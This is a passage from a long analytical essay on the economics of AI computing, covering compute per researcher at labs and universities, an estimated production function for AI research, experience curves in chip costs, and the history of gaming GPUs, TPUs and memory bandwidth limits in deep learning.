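Companies did provide the money, but robots were not the reason. Much of Anthropic's revenue growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Private spending on research had already overtaken public spending before then. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a comparison in which the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind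 laboratory alone.

### Computing per researcher today

The concentration of computing power that Hanson and Moravec argued about has since happened without confiscation. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more from cloud companies. Common models ranged from Nvidia's RTX 3090, a gaming card that cost $1,300, to the A100, a data-centre chip that cost $19,000. The sample was small and recruited through personal contacts and social media, but other evidence is consistent with the results. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a US workshop report, describes universities whose researchers share a few hundred data-centre GPUs, while company clusters can have tens of thousands.

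Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures companies' computing in H100s, a newer Nvidia data-centre chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI bring the total to about 6.1 million, or nearly 40% of the roughly 16 million operating worldwide at the time. Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Its earlier estimate put their share at about 60% at the start of 2024.

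Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026. It used about half its computing for research and training, or roughly 190 H100s per employee. An academic with four A100s has the speed of a little over one H100, so the gap is about 150-fold. It would be wider if one could count only OpenAI's researchers. By the rule above, with prices halving every 2.6 years, an academic on a constant budget would need about 19 years to reach OpenAI's 2025 level.

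Computing per employee has also grown within the companies. OpenAI's capacity rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The company would have needed fewer than 300 staff in 2023 for computing per employee to have stayed level, and it already had many more. The rise at Anthropic appears smaller. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's revenue per employee at $6.6 million over the latest 12 months, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. Combined with total revenue, that implies roughly 5,300 employees, up from about 1,900. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of the year grew 3.8-fold, so compute spending per employee rose by about a third. These numbers are rough because the periods don't match exactly and, as Epoch AI warns, figures for AI companies' staff appear only sporadically.

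Anthropic's computing spending per employee falls within the range of Moravec's scenarios. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, estimates that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That is about $2.2 million per employee a year, or $1.1 million in 1998 money. Moravec's 125 researchers had machines costing $800,000 a year each, or $1.5 million with the correction. But Anthropic has thousands of employees. Hanson's plan assumed a fixed budget, so it required a choice between more people and bigger machines. Companies whose budgets multiplied could have both.

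Anthropic did not shift its money overwhelmingly towards machines either. Its operating costs in that half-year were about $17 billion, and computing made up 53%, close to the 50% in Moravec's first scenario. (The other 47% includes marketing and payments to partners as well as pay, so computing exceeded pay by more than six percentage points.) Meta came closer to Hanson's plan. *Meta's Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'* (Shein, 2025) reports an interview in which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that having the most compute per researcher was a strategic advantage. Because Meta was spending so much on data centres, he thought it made sense to do whatever it took to hire the best 50 to 70 researchers. He had reason to praise this arrangement because he was recruiting at the time, but Meta was also paying for it.

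Researchers have moved to industry along with the largest computers. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70% of new doctorate holders in the field go straight into industry. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI identified none from universities. University computing departments didn't suffer the funding collapse that Moravec feared concentration would cause. Median research spending at US departments that grant doctorates rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. But this funding is becoming concentrated too, since most of the latest year's growth went to the best-funded departments.

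These figures suggest that the largest machine is the one that matters for building frontier models, but they are weaker evidence about where ideas come from. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that institutions with more computing power published more papers, most clearly in industry, but that some highly cited papers came from institutions with little. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for papers at leading language-processing conferences. Citations are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI, but these results suggest that a researcher with a small machine can still contribute.

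Khandelwal and colleagues estimated what such a machine can train by timing short stretches of training and calculating how long the full run would take. Two RTX 3090 gaming cards could train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in 109 days, while four H100s could do it in eight. The two gaming cards would need almost 20 years to train a version about seven times larger. An academic can therefore test an idea on a small model but has to rely on someone else to find out whether it works on a large one.

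### Estimating Hanson's production function

Twenty-seven years after Hanson asked for a production function, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated one for AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their formula combines research computing K and labour L:

research effort = [γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

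Here γ is the weight on computing, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing per worker. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory can make up for missing researchers with machines fairly easily. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the work; at zero, extra machines are useless without extra people.

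Whitfill and Wu got two incompatible estimates of σ, depending on how they measured computing. Using raw computing, they estimated σ at 2.58, because computing had become much cheaper relative to researchers and companies had bought much more of it per employee. But to show that a new method works, researchers may have to test it on a model nearly as large as the best ones, and those models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to pay. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead, σ was about zero.

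Neither estimate is secure. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate falls to 0.89, just on the complements side, when they calculate the price of computing differently.

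The two values can still show what is at stake in Moravec's scenarios. The table below gives annual research effort as a percentage of what the 1,000 researchers achieve, with the whole $200 million spent. The first and last columns weight people and machines equally. The middle column sets σ to 1 and uses a labour share of 70%, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes from US data on research and development in general.

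| Researchers | σ = 2.58 | Labour share of 70% | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 95% | 70% | 50% |
| 125 | 80% | 28% | 13% |
| 10 | 68% | 5% | 1% |

If people and machines are easy substitutes, dismissing half the researchers reduces research effort only slightly and brings the hardware forward by 1.6 years, so Hanson's plan might well work. With the 70% labour share, the same budget would do better with 1,400 researchers and smaller machines, which is the opposite of his plan. Keeping only ten researchers looks tolerable only in the first column, and no company has tried anything like it, so the 68% figure extrapolates far beyond the data.

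Computing can now also do some of the researchers' work, which weakens Moravec's objection that a few people can make only a few attempts. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, AI programs that write and test software, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Mint reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But more code doesn't mean proportionally more discoveries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if agents can do only some parts of research, a shortage of people for the other parts will limit progress, and extra computing for the agents will help less and less.

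## How mass markets made chips cheap and how gaming cards came to train AI

The gaming cards that many academics use cost a fraction of what data-centre chips do. Part of the gap is profit, since Nvidia can charge companies more than it can charge gamers. But gaming cards are also cheaper because Nvidia can spread their costs across a mass market.

### Why volume lowers the price

Some of a chip's costs stay the same however many the maker sells. Designing a new chip takes two or three years and tens of millions of dollars, and a modern factory costs billions. Other costs, such as silicon and testing, arise again for every chip. If F is the fixed cost, N the number sold and v the cost of making one more, then:

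average cost = F/N + v

Suppose a design costs $50 million and each chip costs $100 to make. Ten thousand researchers would have to pay $5,100 each for a chip that ten million gamers could buy for $105. Factories spread their fixed costs even more widely, because one production line can make chips for phones, games and data centres.

Makers also improve with practice. They find the causes of defects, waste less silicon and run their machines faster. In many industries, the cost of a product has fallen by roughly the same share each time cumulative output, the total number made so far, has doubled. Economists call this pattern the experience curve:

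C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − s)

Here C(n) is the cost of the nth unit and s is the share by which the cost falls each time n doubles. If s is 20%, b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $1,000, the second then costs $800, the fourth $640 and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, about $107.

Each doubling of cumulative output takes more chips than the last. A maker that has produced a million chips must make another million to cut the cost per chip by another 20%. If sales grow by 15% a year, cumulative output eventually doubles about every five years, and on this curve the cost falls by about 4% a year. If sales double every year, the cost falls by 20% a year.

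The curve describes past data and doesn't prove that volume causes the savings. A chip can also get cheaper for some other reason, which leads people to buy more of it.

### McCluskey's forecast from shipments

Peter McCluskey, who writes about investing and AI, applied this idea to AI hardware in *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (Bayesian Investor, 2017). He thought physics could show the limits of chips but not much about the cost of making them, and that experience curves had a better record of predicting that cost. To use one, he needed to know how fast shipments of AI hardware would grow.

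McCluskey had little data for forecasting growth in AI hardware. Sales of Cray supercomputers had grown about 12% a year, from $8.8 million in 1976 to just over $200 million in 2003, while Nvidia's sales to data centres and carmakers suggested growth of anywhere between 15% and 100% a year. He was at first inclined to treat 15% as the minimum, but made it his median forecast after noticing that shipments of ordinary processors had grown by only about 15% a year between 1995 and 2010. That had been enough to sustain Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, and he saw little reason to expect more from AI hardware. He attributed much of Nvidia's recent growth to fads. He reasoned that similar growth in shipments should bring similar savings, so the cost of AI computing would keep falling about tenfold per decade until after 2030.

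The market grew far faster than 15% a year. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about $39 billion of spending on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, after adjusting for inflation. McCluskey forecast shipments, not spending, but for shipments to have grown by only 15% a year, the average price of a chip would have had to nearly quadruple between 2023 and 2025. Newer chips cost more, but Epoch AI's price for the H100, which accounted for more spending than any other chip in those years, fell from $30,000 to $26,000.

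His forecast that costs would fall tenfold per decade was closer. That rate means about 26% more calculation per dollar each year, and Epoch AI measured a 49% annual increase from 2023 to 2025. Costs fell faster when sales grew faster, as the experience curve predicts.

However, the curve fits the forecast poorly. Growth of 15% a year quadruples output in a decade, which is only two doublings, so each doubling would have to cut costs by 68% to make computing ten times cheaper. If output is measured in calculations instead of chips, and each chip does ten times as many for the same price, output grows 40-fold and each doubling needs to cut costs by only 35%. But this version assumes the improvement that the curve is supposed to predict.

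The experience curve tracks the cost of making a product, but buyers also pay the seller's profit. Epoch AI estimates that customers had spent about $28 billion on H100s and the closely related H200s by the end of 2023 and $125 billion by the end of 2025, more than four times as much. If each doubling of cumulative sales cut costs by 20%, the cost of making an H100 would have fallen by over a third, but its price fell by 13%. Either Nvidia's costs fell more slowly than that or it kept most of the savings.

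### Training a network by drawing rectangles

GPUs became cheap because gamers wanted hardware that could calculate the colours of millions of pixels many times a second. AI researchers could use GPUs only after they became programmable. *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing* (Peddie, 2026) dates this change to about 2001, when programmers could first write short programs, called shaders, to control how a GPU colours each pixel. Shaders could also do arithmetic unrelated to pictures.

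In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) trained a neural network on a graphics card. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, and most of its work is multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. They stored those numbers as if they were images and had the card "draw" each result as a rectangle of pixels.

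Their network, which recognised handwritten digits, trained up to 3.3 times faster on Nvidia's GeForce 6800 Ultra than on a Pentium 4, an ordinary desktop processor. But Intel's own mathematical software more than doubled the Pentium's speed, which reduced the card's advantage to about 1.5 times. A card from Nvidia's rival ATI was faster still, but its arithmetic was so imprecise that the trained network made about twice as many errors.

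Even so, Steinkraus and colleagues thought graphics cards had a future in AI because of their price. They wrote that building special hardware for machine learning usually ended in disaster, and one of them had watched or joined several such projects. The machines were expensive and unreliable, came with little software and were obsolete within a few years. A high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500 because manufacturers mass-produced it for consumers. Its faster successor would also run the same programs.

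By 2009, graphics cards had a much larger advantage. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) compared a GeForce GTX 280 gaming card with a dual-core desktop processor. The card trained their smallest network 13 times faster. It trained their largest, which had 45 million connections, 73 times faster, processing a million examples in 29 minutes instead of almost 35 hours. Other researchers' networks of this type had fewer than 4 million connections, but Raina and colleagues could train one with about 100 million in around a day instead of several weeks. The gain was only about tenfold for another design, which involved many small calculations.

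### CUDA and AlexNet

Nvidia's CUDA software, announced in 2006, let Raina and colleagues program the company's GPUs directly in C, a common programming language, instead of disguising their arithmetic as graphics. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that investors reacted badly to CUDA. Nvidia was spending billions of dollars to reach a small scientific market, and by the end of 2008, a year when most shares fell, its shares had lost 70% of their value. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped to attract customers in fields such as weather simulation and oil exploration, and wasn't thinking specifically of neural networks.

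Gamers therefore deserve only part of the credit. Their purchases made the chips cheap, but Nvidia paid for CUDA because it expected profits from other customers. The expected profit was a market incentive, although it had little to do with AI.

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, was among the first to benefit. In 2009 his group used CUDA to train a network that recognised speech. Hinton told a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company refused. His students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever trained AlexNet, a network that identifies objects in photographs, on two GTX 580 gaming cards.

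*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes AlexNet, a network with eight layers and about 60 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The first five layers are convolutional and apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. The other three are fully connected and combine the results into a guess. Each convolutional layer holds at most 1% of the parameters, yet removing any of them made the network less accurate. Krizhevsky split the network between two GTX 580 gaming cards because each had only 3 gigabytes of memory. Training took five to six days. The GTX 580 had launched in 2010 at $499, so the pair cost roughly $1,000, or somewhat more for the version with extra memory.

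In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a program had five guesses at the main object in each photograph. The Toronto team's entry missed it 15.3% of the time, and the runner-up 26.2%. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, which took several times as much computing as training one. A single network missed 18.2%. The team thought it could improve its results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets, much as Moravec had planned to wait for faster computers.

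Nvidia designed the GTX 580 for games, without special support for neural networks. In Tom's Hardware's *Two GTX 580s in SLI are responsible for the AI we have*, Huang credits AlexNet with turning the company towards AI, which led it to build chips with dedicated AI circuits.

### The hardware lottery

AlexNet's basic design was more than twenty years old. Yann LeCun had developed convolutional networks at Bell Labs to read handwritten digits, and by the mid-1990s banks were using them to process cheques. A network he described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters. AlexNet had only one more layer but about a thousand times as many parameters.

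Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, calls cases like this a "hardware lottery", which an idea wins if it suits the hardware and software researchers already have, even if other ideas are better. Ordinary processors run a program largely one step at a time, which was adequate for the rule-based programs that dominated AI until the 1990s. Neural networks, however, need huge numbers of multiplications that can be done in parallel. Some researchers argued for parallel machines in the early 1980s, but without a consumer market these machines had too few buyers to cover their costs, and ordinary processors improved so quickly that they soon overtook most specialized designs.

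The 2005 experiment shows how hardware can influence the choice of method. Steinkraus and colleagues considered several well-known alternatives to neural networks, including support vector machines and decision trees. They ruled these out because they fetched data from memory too often to run well on a graphics card, not because they were less accurate.

Hooker thinks the hardware lottery may still be going on. Capsule networks, a newer design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs, which manufacturers have tuned for the arithmetic of today's networks. If human-level AI depended on an idea that current chips handle badly, a chart of computation per dollar would make it look closer than it was. Nobody can tell how likely this is, because researchers seldom test an idea at full scale on hardware that doesn't suit it.

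### Would deep learning have come later without gamers?

Without graphics cards, a university laboratory could have waited years longer to train AlexNet. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* cites an estimate that the work ordinary processors do per dollar has grown tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940. If ordinary processors did 10 to 73 times less work per dollar than graphics cards, in line with Raina and colleagues' measurements, then at that rate Hinton's students would have had to wait about 8 to 14 years to train it on the same budget. That puts AlexNet between 2020 and 2026.

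The upper end of this range is probably too late, because it assumes that a processor costs as much as a graphics card and that programmers would not have found ways to use processors better. In the 2005 experiment, better software alone removed more than half of the graphics card's advantage.

A rich company might not have had to wait for gaming cards. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million internet images. Training took three days on 1,000 Google machines, which had 16,000 processor cores in total and used no gaming cards. The network then set a record on a version of ImageNet with about 20,000 categories, although it was right only 15.8% of the time.

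Google's 16,000 processor cores had more than enough power for AlexNet. At the highest ratio Raina and colleagues measured, two gaming cards did the work of about 300 cores. AlexNet's GTX 580s were faster than the card they tested, so the true number was probably higher, but still a small fraction of 16,000. But programmers would have had to divide the work efficiently among many machines, which is difficult. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013) describes adding machines and switching to GPUs as two routes to larger networks, each with its own engineering problems. The GPU route turned out to be much cheaper, since the system in the paper needed only three machines to train a billion-connection network.

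Gaming cards therefore mattered most to people with little money. Google could pay for the same amount of computing without them, but it's less clear that the company would have used it to train something like AlexNet. LeCun called the Toronto result "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision", and within months Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his students had formed. Without the Toronto result, companies would have had weaker evidence that neural networks were worth the investment.

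The supply of data also limited how early the breakthrough could come. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began building ImageNet, which eventually held 14 million labelled photographs. Her team calculated that student helpers would need more than 18 years to do the work. The team finished in two by hiring people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Even with a 2012 graphics card, LeCun could not have trained AlexNet in the 1990s, because no comparable collection of images existed. CUDA came out three years before ImageNet did, which suggests that a lack of data held back this result for longer than a lack of suitable chips.

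But another task might have shown that neural networks worked. Hinton's group had surprisingly good results with speech in 2009 without ImageNet. Methods had also improved. On his blog, Bayesian Investor, McCluskey quotes Hinton's list of problems with earlier networks: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, and researchers had chosen poor starting values and the wrong mathematical function for the units. McCluskey suspected that faster hardware helped to fix the last problem. Researchers found the better function by experiment, after avoiding it on theoretical grounds, and faster computers let them run more experiments.

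A delay of a few years seems more likely than one of 14, because by 2012 Google had the machines and anyone could use ImageNet. Human-level AI would probably have been delayed even less, because factories would have kept improving chips for phones and other computers, and researchers who started later would have had better hardware from the beginning.

### The trend in calculation per dollar

Epoch AI collected prices and speeds for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The table compares Epoch's results with the estimate for ordinary processors and with two later measurements.

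| Hardware | Period | Time for calculation per dollar to double |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors | Since 1940 | 2.3 years |
| All 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
| GPUs common in AI research | 2006–2021 | 2.1 years |
| Best-value GPUs each month | 2006–2021 | 3.0 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs | Mid-2000s to 2025 | About 2.5 years |
| AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

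Until 2021, computation per dollar improved no faster on GPUs than it had on ordinary processors over a longer period. GPUs gave AI a large jump because they suited neural networks, not because their prices fell unusually fast. The GPUs common in AI research appear to have improved more quickly, but the difference is within the margin of error. Epoch AI suspects the difference arose partly because laboratories bought better cards as they spent more.

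The row for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs combines two trends. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that speed at standard 32-bit precision doubled every 1.67 years while the release price doubled every 5.03 years. Subtracting the price rate from the speed rate gives 1/1.67 − 1/5.03 = 0.4 doublings of speed per dollar a year, or one every 2.5 years. Memory doubled about every 3.3 years, so the same subtraction implies that memory per dollar doubled only about once a decade. This slower growth in memory matters for Moravec's comparison because gaming cards have reached his estimate of the brain's speed but not of its memory.

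The best gaming cards improved a little faster than the average GPU until 2022. Ponce's *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* charts a rise from about 500 million FLOP per second per dollar for the GTX 280 in 2008 to over 50 billion for AMD's RX 7900 XTX in 2022. That is a hundredfold gain in 14 years, or a doubling every 2.1 years. The RTX 5090 of 2025 provides about 52 billion at its launch price, hardly any improvement. But it is a top-of-the-range card and may be poor value for its generation, so this one comparison doesn't prove that the trend has stopped.

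The measure also misses some recent progress. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025, last updated in October) uses the same 32-bit standard and notes that AI training usually relies on shorter, less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. It counts only the purchase price, not electricity or cooling.

Epoch AI's newest estimate, which uses data to the end of 2025, handles precision differently. It multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so switching to shorter numbers doesn't count as a gain by itself. By this measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of data-centre chips.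 If 49% a year became the long-run rate, a project with a hundred times the typical budget would be about 11 years ahead of the others, instead of 17.

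## When specialised chips beat the ones consumers buy

Blackwell chips deliver more calculation per dollar partly because Nvidia designed them for AI. For most of the field's history, designing hardware for AI wasted money. Moravec complained about this in 1998, as did Steinkraus and colleagues in 2005.

### Five years late

Moravec told Hanson that robotics programmes had spent decades trying to build cheap special-purpose supercomputers for vision. Each attempt took about five years to get the hardware and the compilers (the software that translates a program for a particular machine) working well enough for real vision research. By then ordinary computers could do the same work for less.

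In his 1998 paper, Moravec wrote that a universal machine may need ten or more times the resources of one built for a single task. But by his figures, computers in the 1980s doubled in capacity every 18 months, which is about tenfold in five years. A vision machine designed to be ten times better than general-purpose computers therefore had no advantage left by the time researchers could use it.

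The Connection Machine was an especially large effort of this kind. The CM-2 model that AI laboratories used linked 4,096 tiny processors in a grid. It worked well on problems that divide neatly into a grid, such as calculating the stresses in a solid object. In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical at the manufacturer, Thinking Machines, and tried about six ways of fitting his robot-mapping program onto a CM-2. The program had to realign two grids repeatedly, so the processors spent much of their time passing data to one another. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

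Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect in the same discussion, accepted this history but doubted that the rule always held. His counterexample was Deep Blue, which combined a general-purpose computer with 256 special chips that evaluated chess positions. Moravec had rated those chips as equal, for chess, to a universal computer of 3 million MIPS, although Deep Blue's general-purpose power was only about 1,000 MIPS. If ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months, they need more than 17 years to close a 3,000-fold gap, so a five-year delay would hardly have mattered.

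Clemmensen wanted to extend the idea to other tasks with reprogrammable chips, whose circuits the owner can rearrange. He guessed that a $20 chip could hold one chess evaluator, so 256 of them would add less than $6,000 to the price of a desktop computer. His conclusion that the hardware for human-level AI already existed went too far, because 3 million MIPS is only the speed an ordinary computer would need to play the same chess. Nobody knew of a similarly short calculation that would produce intelligence if a machine repeated it often enough.

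Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helped, and mentioned the graphics chips then appearing in home computers. But he thought the advantage might not last. Motorola was leaving the modem-chip business because ordinary processors had become fast enough to do a modem's job in software. Clemmensen replied that newer, faster modems needed special chips again.

### The condition for a special chip to pay

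Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, built a model of this choice. According to The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* (2019), it has four inputs: the fixed cost of developing the special chip, the number sold, its speed advantage, and how fast ordinary processors improve. In outline, the special chip pays if:

F/N < B

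F/N is again the fixed cost per chip, and B is what the extra speed is worth to one buyer, after any difference in manufacturing cost, before ordinary chips catch up. If the special chip starts out S times as fast and ordinary chips improve by a fraction g each year, they catch up after:

t = log S / log(1 + g) years

Ordinary processors improved by 48% a year in the early 2000s but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. The table lists break-even sales from The Next Platform and from Computer System Design Lab slides on the model. It also includes two calculated figures, the time to catch up and the fixed cost per chip if the design costs $50 million.

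| Yearly improvement in ordinary chips | Speed advantage | Time to catch up | Sales needed | Fixed cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 100× | 11.7 years | 83,000 | $600 |
| 48% | 2× | 1.8 years | 1,000,000 | $50 |
| 8% | 100× | 60 years | 15,000 | $3,300 |
| 8% | 2× | 9 years | 83,000 | $600 |

In the early 2000s, a specialised chip with a market of 83,000 units had to be a hundred times faster than ordinary chips to be worth building. A decade later, it had to be only twice as fast. In both cases, ordinary chips would have taken roughly ten years to catch up. So Moravec, and Steinkraus and colleagues, were right about the hardware of their time. Their rule failed later because ordinary processors began to improve more slowly.

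The cost of rewriting software can still make a specialised chip uneconomic. The Next Platform reports that Thompson and Spanuth estimate this cost at $11 per line. Rewriting a million-line program would therefore add $11 million, or about $130 per chip for 83,000 chips.

### Google's Tensor Processing Unit

Google had considered specialised chips since 2006 but rejected them because its data centres had spare capacity that was almost free. It changed its mind in 2013 after a projection that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, running speech-recognition neural networks would require Google to double its data centres (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). Its engineers set out to make an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, and they designed, built and installed it in 15 months.

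The core of this chip, the Tensor Processing Unit or TPU, is a grid of 256 by 256 small circuits, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The chip first loads part of the network's parameters into the grid. The input then moves across the grid, and each circuit passes its result straight to its neighbour, which saves the time and energy of storing it. The numbers have only 8 bits, which is usually precise enough for inference, and multiplying them can take a sixth of the energy and chip area that 16-bit decimal numbers need. Control circuits take up just 2% of the chip's area, far less than in a general-purpose processor.

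Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel server processor and Nvidia's K80, a data-centre GPU, on six programs that represented 95% of Google's neural-network inference. On average, the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as either chip and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt. The researchers worked for Google, which designed the TPU, and compared it with the hardware in Google's data centres in 2015. They left out a newer Nvidia GPU because its memory lacked error protection. Even so, the gap was much larger than the tenfold advantage that used to vanish in five years.

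Using neural networks also avoided most of the software cost. Each of the six programs had 100 to 1,500 lines, because a network's abilities lie in its parameters, not its code. At $11 a line, rewriting one would cost $1,100 to $16,500. Google still had to write a compiler, but one compiler served every network.

Nvidia took a similar step in 2017, when it began adding matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, to its data-centre GPUs. A study of AI hardware, republished by ALLPCB, found that these units, working with 16-bit numbers, were roughly ten times as fast as the same chips' ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The chips could still run older CUDA programs, so customers didn't have to rewrite them.

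By 2026, AI chip makers sold enough chips to easily recover the cost of designing them. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter. Even a design that cost $1 billion would add only $1,250 per chip if the cost were spread over that quarter's shipments alone.

### Why chips wait for data

A faster multiplier doesn't speed up a chip if memory can't supply numbers quickly enough. Slow memory limited four of the six programs Google tested on its first TPU. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the TPU would have run three times as fast with the memory used in Nvidia's K80 GPU.

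Language models make the problem worse. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read every parameter the model uses from memory. The RTX 5090 gaming card can read 1,792 gigabytes a second, so with a model of 20 billion one-byte parameters it can write at most 90 tokens a second for one user. Each token takes about 40 billion operations. The card's ordinary circuits could do enough operations for 2,600 tokens a second, so they are idle about 97% of the time.

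Serving many users together helps, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. But it must also store intermediate results for the text each user has exchanged with the model, which take a lot of memory when an AI agent works through a long task. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report that such work now makes up most commercial inference.

Accelerators, the chips made mainly for AI and sold to data centres, address this with high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers stack several layers of memory right beside the processor and link the two with thousands of connections. Memory has still fallen behind computing speed. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a new inference chip, says that GPU arithmetic keeps getting faster but memory increasingly limits how much of it language models can use. In the study that ALLPCB republished, computing speed doubled every 2.3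 years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, doubled every 4.1 years. At those rates, computing speed grows 20-fold in a decade and bandwidth only about fivefold.

Links between chips matter because no single chip has enough memory for the largest models. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs Supercharge MoE AI, Boosting Performance Up to 10X* explains that developers have to spread a model with over a trillion parameters across many processors, which exchange intermediate results. Jung (2025), in *Compute Can't Handle the Truth*, argues that this communication often takes up most of the running time in large systems. His employer, Panmnesia, develops technology for linking chips and memory, so it benefits if customers accept this argument. However, Moravec had the same problem with the CM-2.

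Epoch AI's index of inference performance, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, estimates how much difference memory and links make. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request in the index's task comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier text, already in memory, and about 1,000 new ones. The index estimates how many such requests a chip can handle at once.

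Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that, by this measure, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell accelerator, has about 25 times the capacity of an H100. Its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. The GB300 also has eight times the capacity of an H200, which implies that an H200 has about three times the capacity of an H100. The H200 and H100 have the same arithmetic speed, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and can read it faster. Capacity can grow by a larger factor than memory because the model takes up a fixed amount of memory. If a model fills 400 gigabytes, eight H100s have 240 gigabytes left for users' text and eight H200s have 728, about three times as much.

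Nvidia sells nearly the same chip in groups of eight and, as the GB300, in groups of 72 with fast links between all the chips. The index gives each chip in the large group about 1.9 times the capacity of one in a group of eight, but that advantage depends on the workload. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* lists test results for DeepSeek R1, a language model, in which 288 GB300s produced about 8,700 tokens per second each, while chips in a group of eight produced about 8,800. Those tests use far less text per request than the index assumes, so they show little of the large group's advantage.

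The index is also calculated rather than measured. When Epoch AI tested the GB300 with Kimi K3, a large open model, it got about half the predicted output. Comparisons between chips may be more reliable than the totals. In Epoch's model, Nvidia's next accelerator, the VR200, has 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, and HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports an industry test in which the VR200 was 95% faster.

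### A gaming card beside an accelerator

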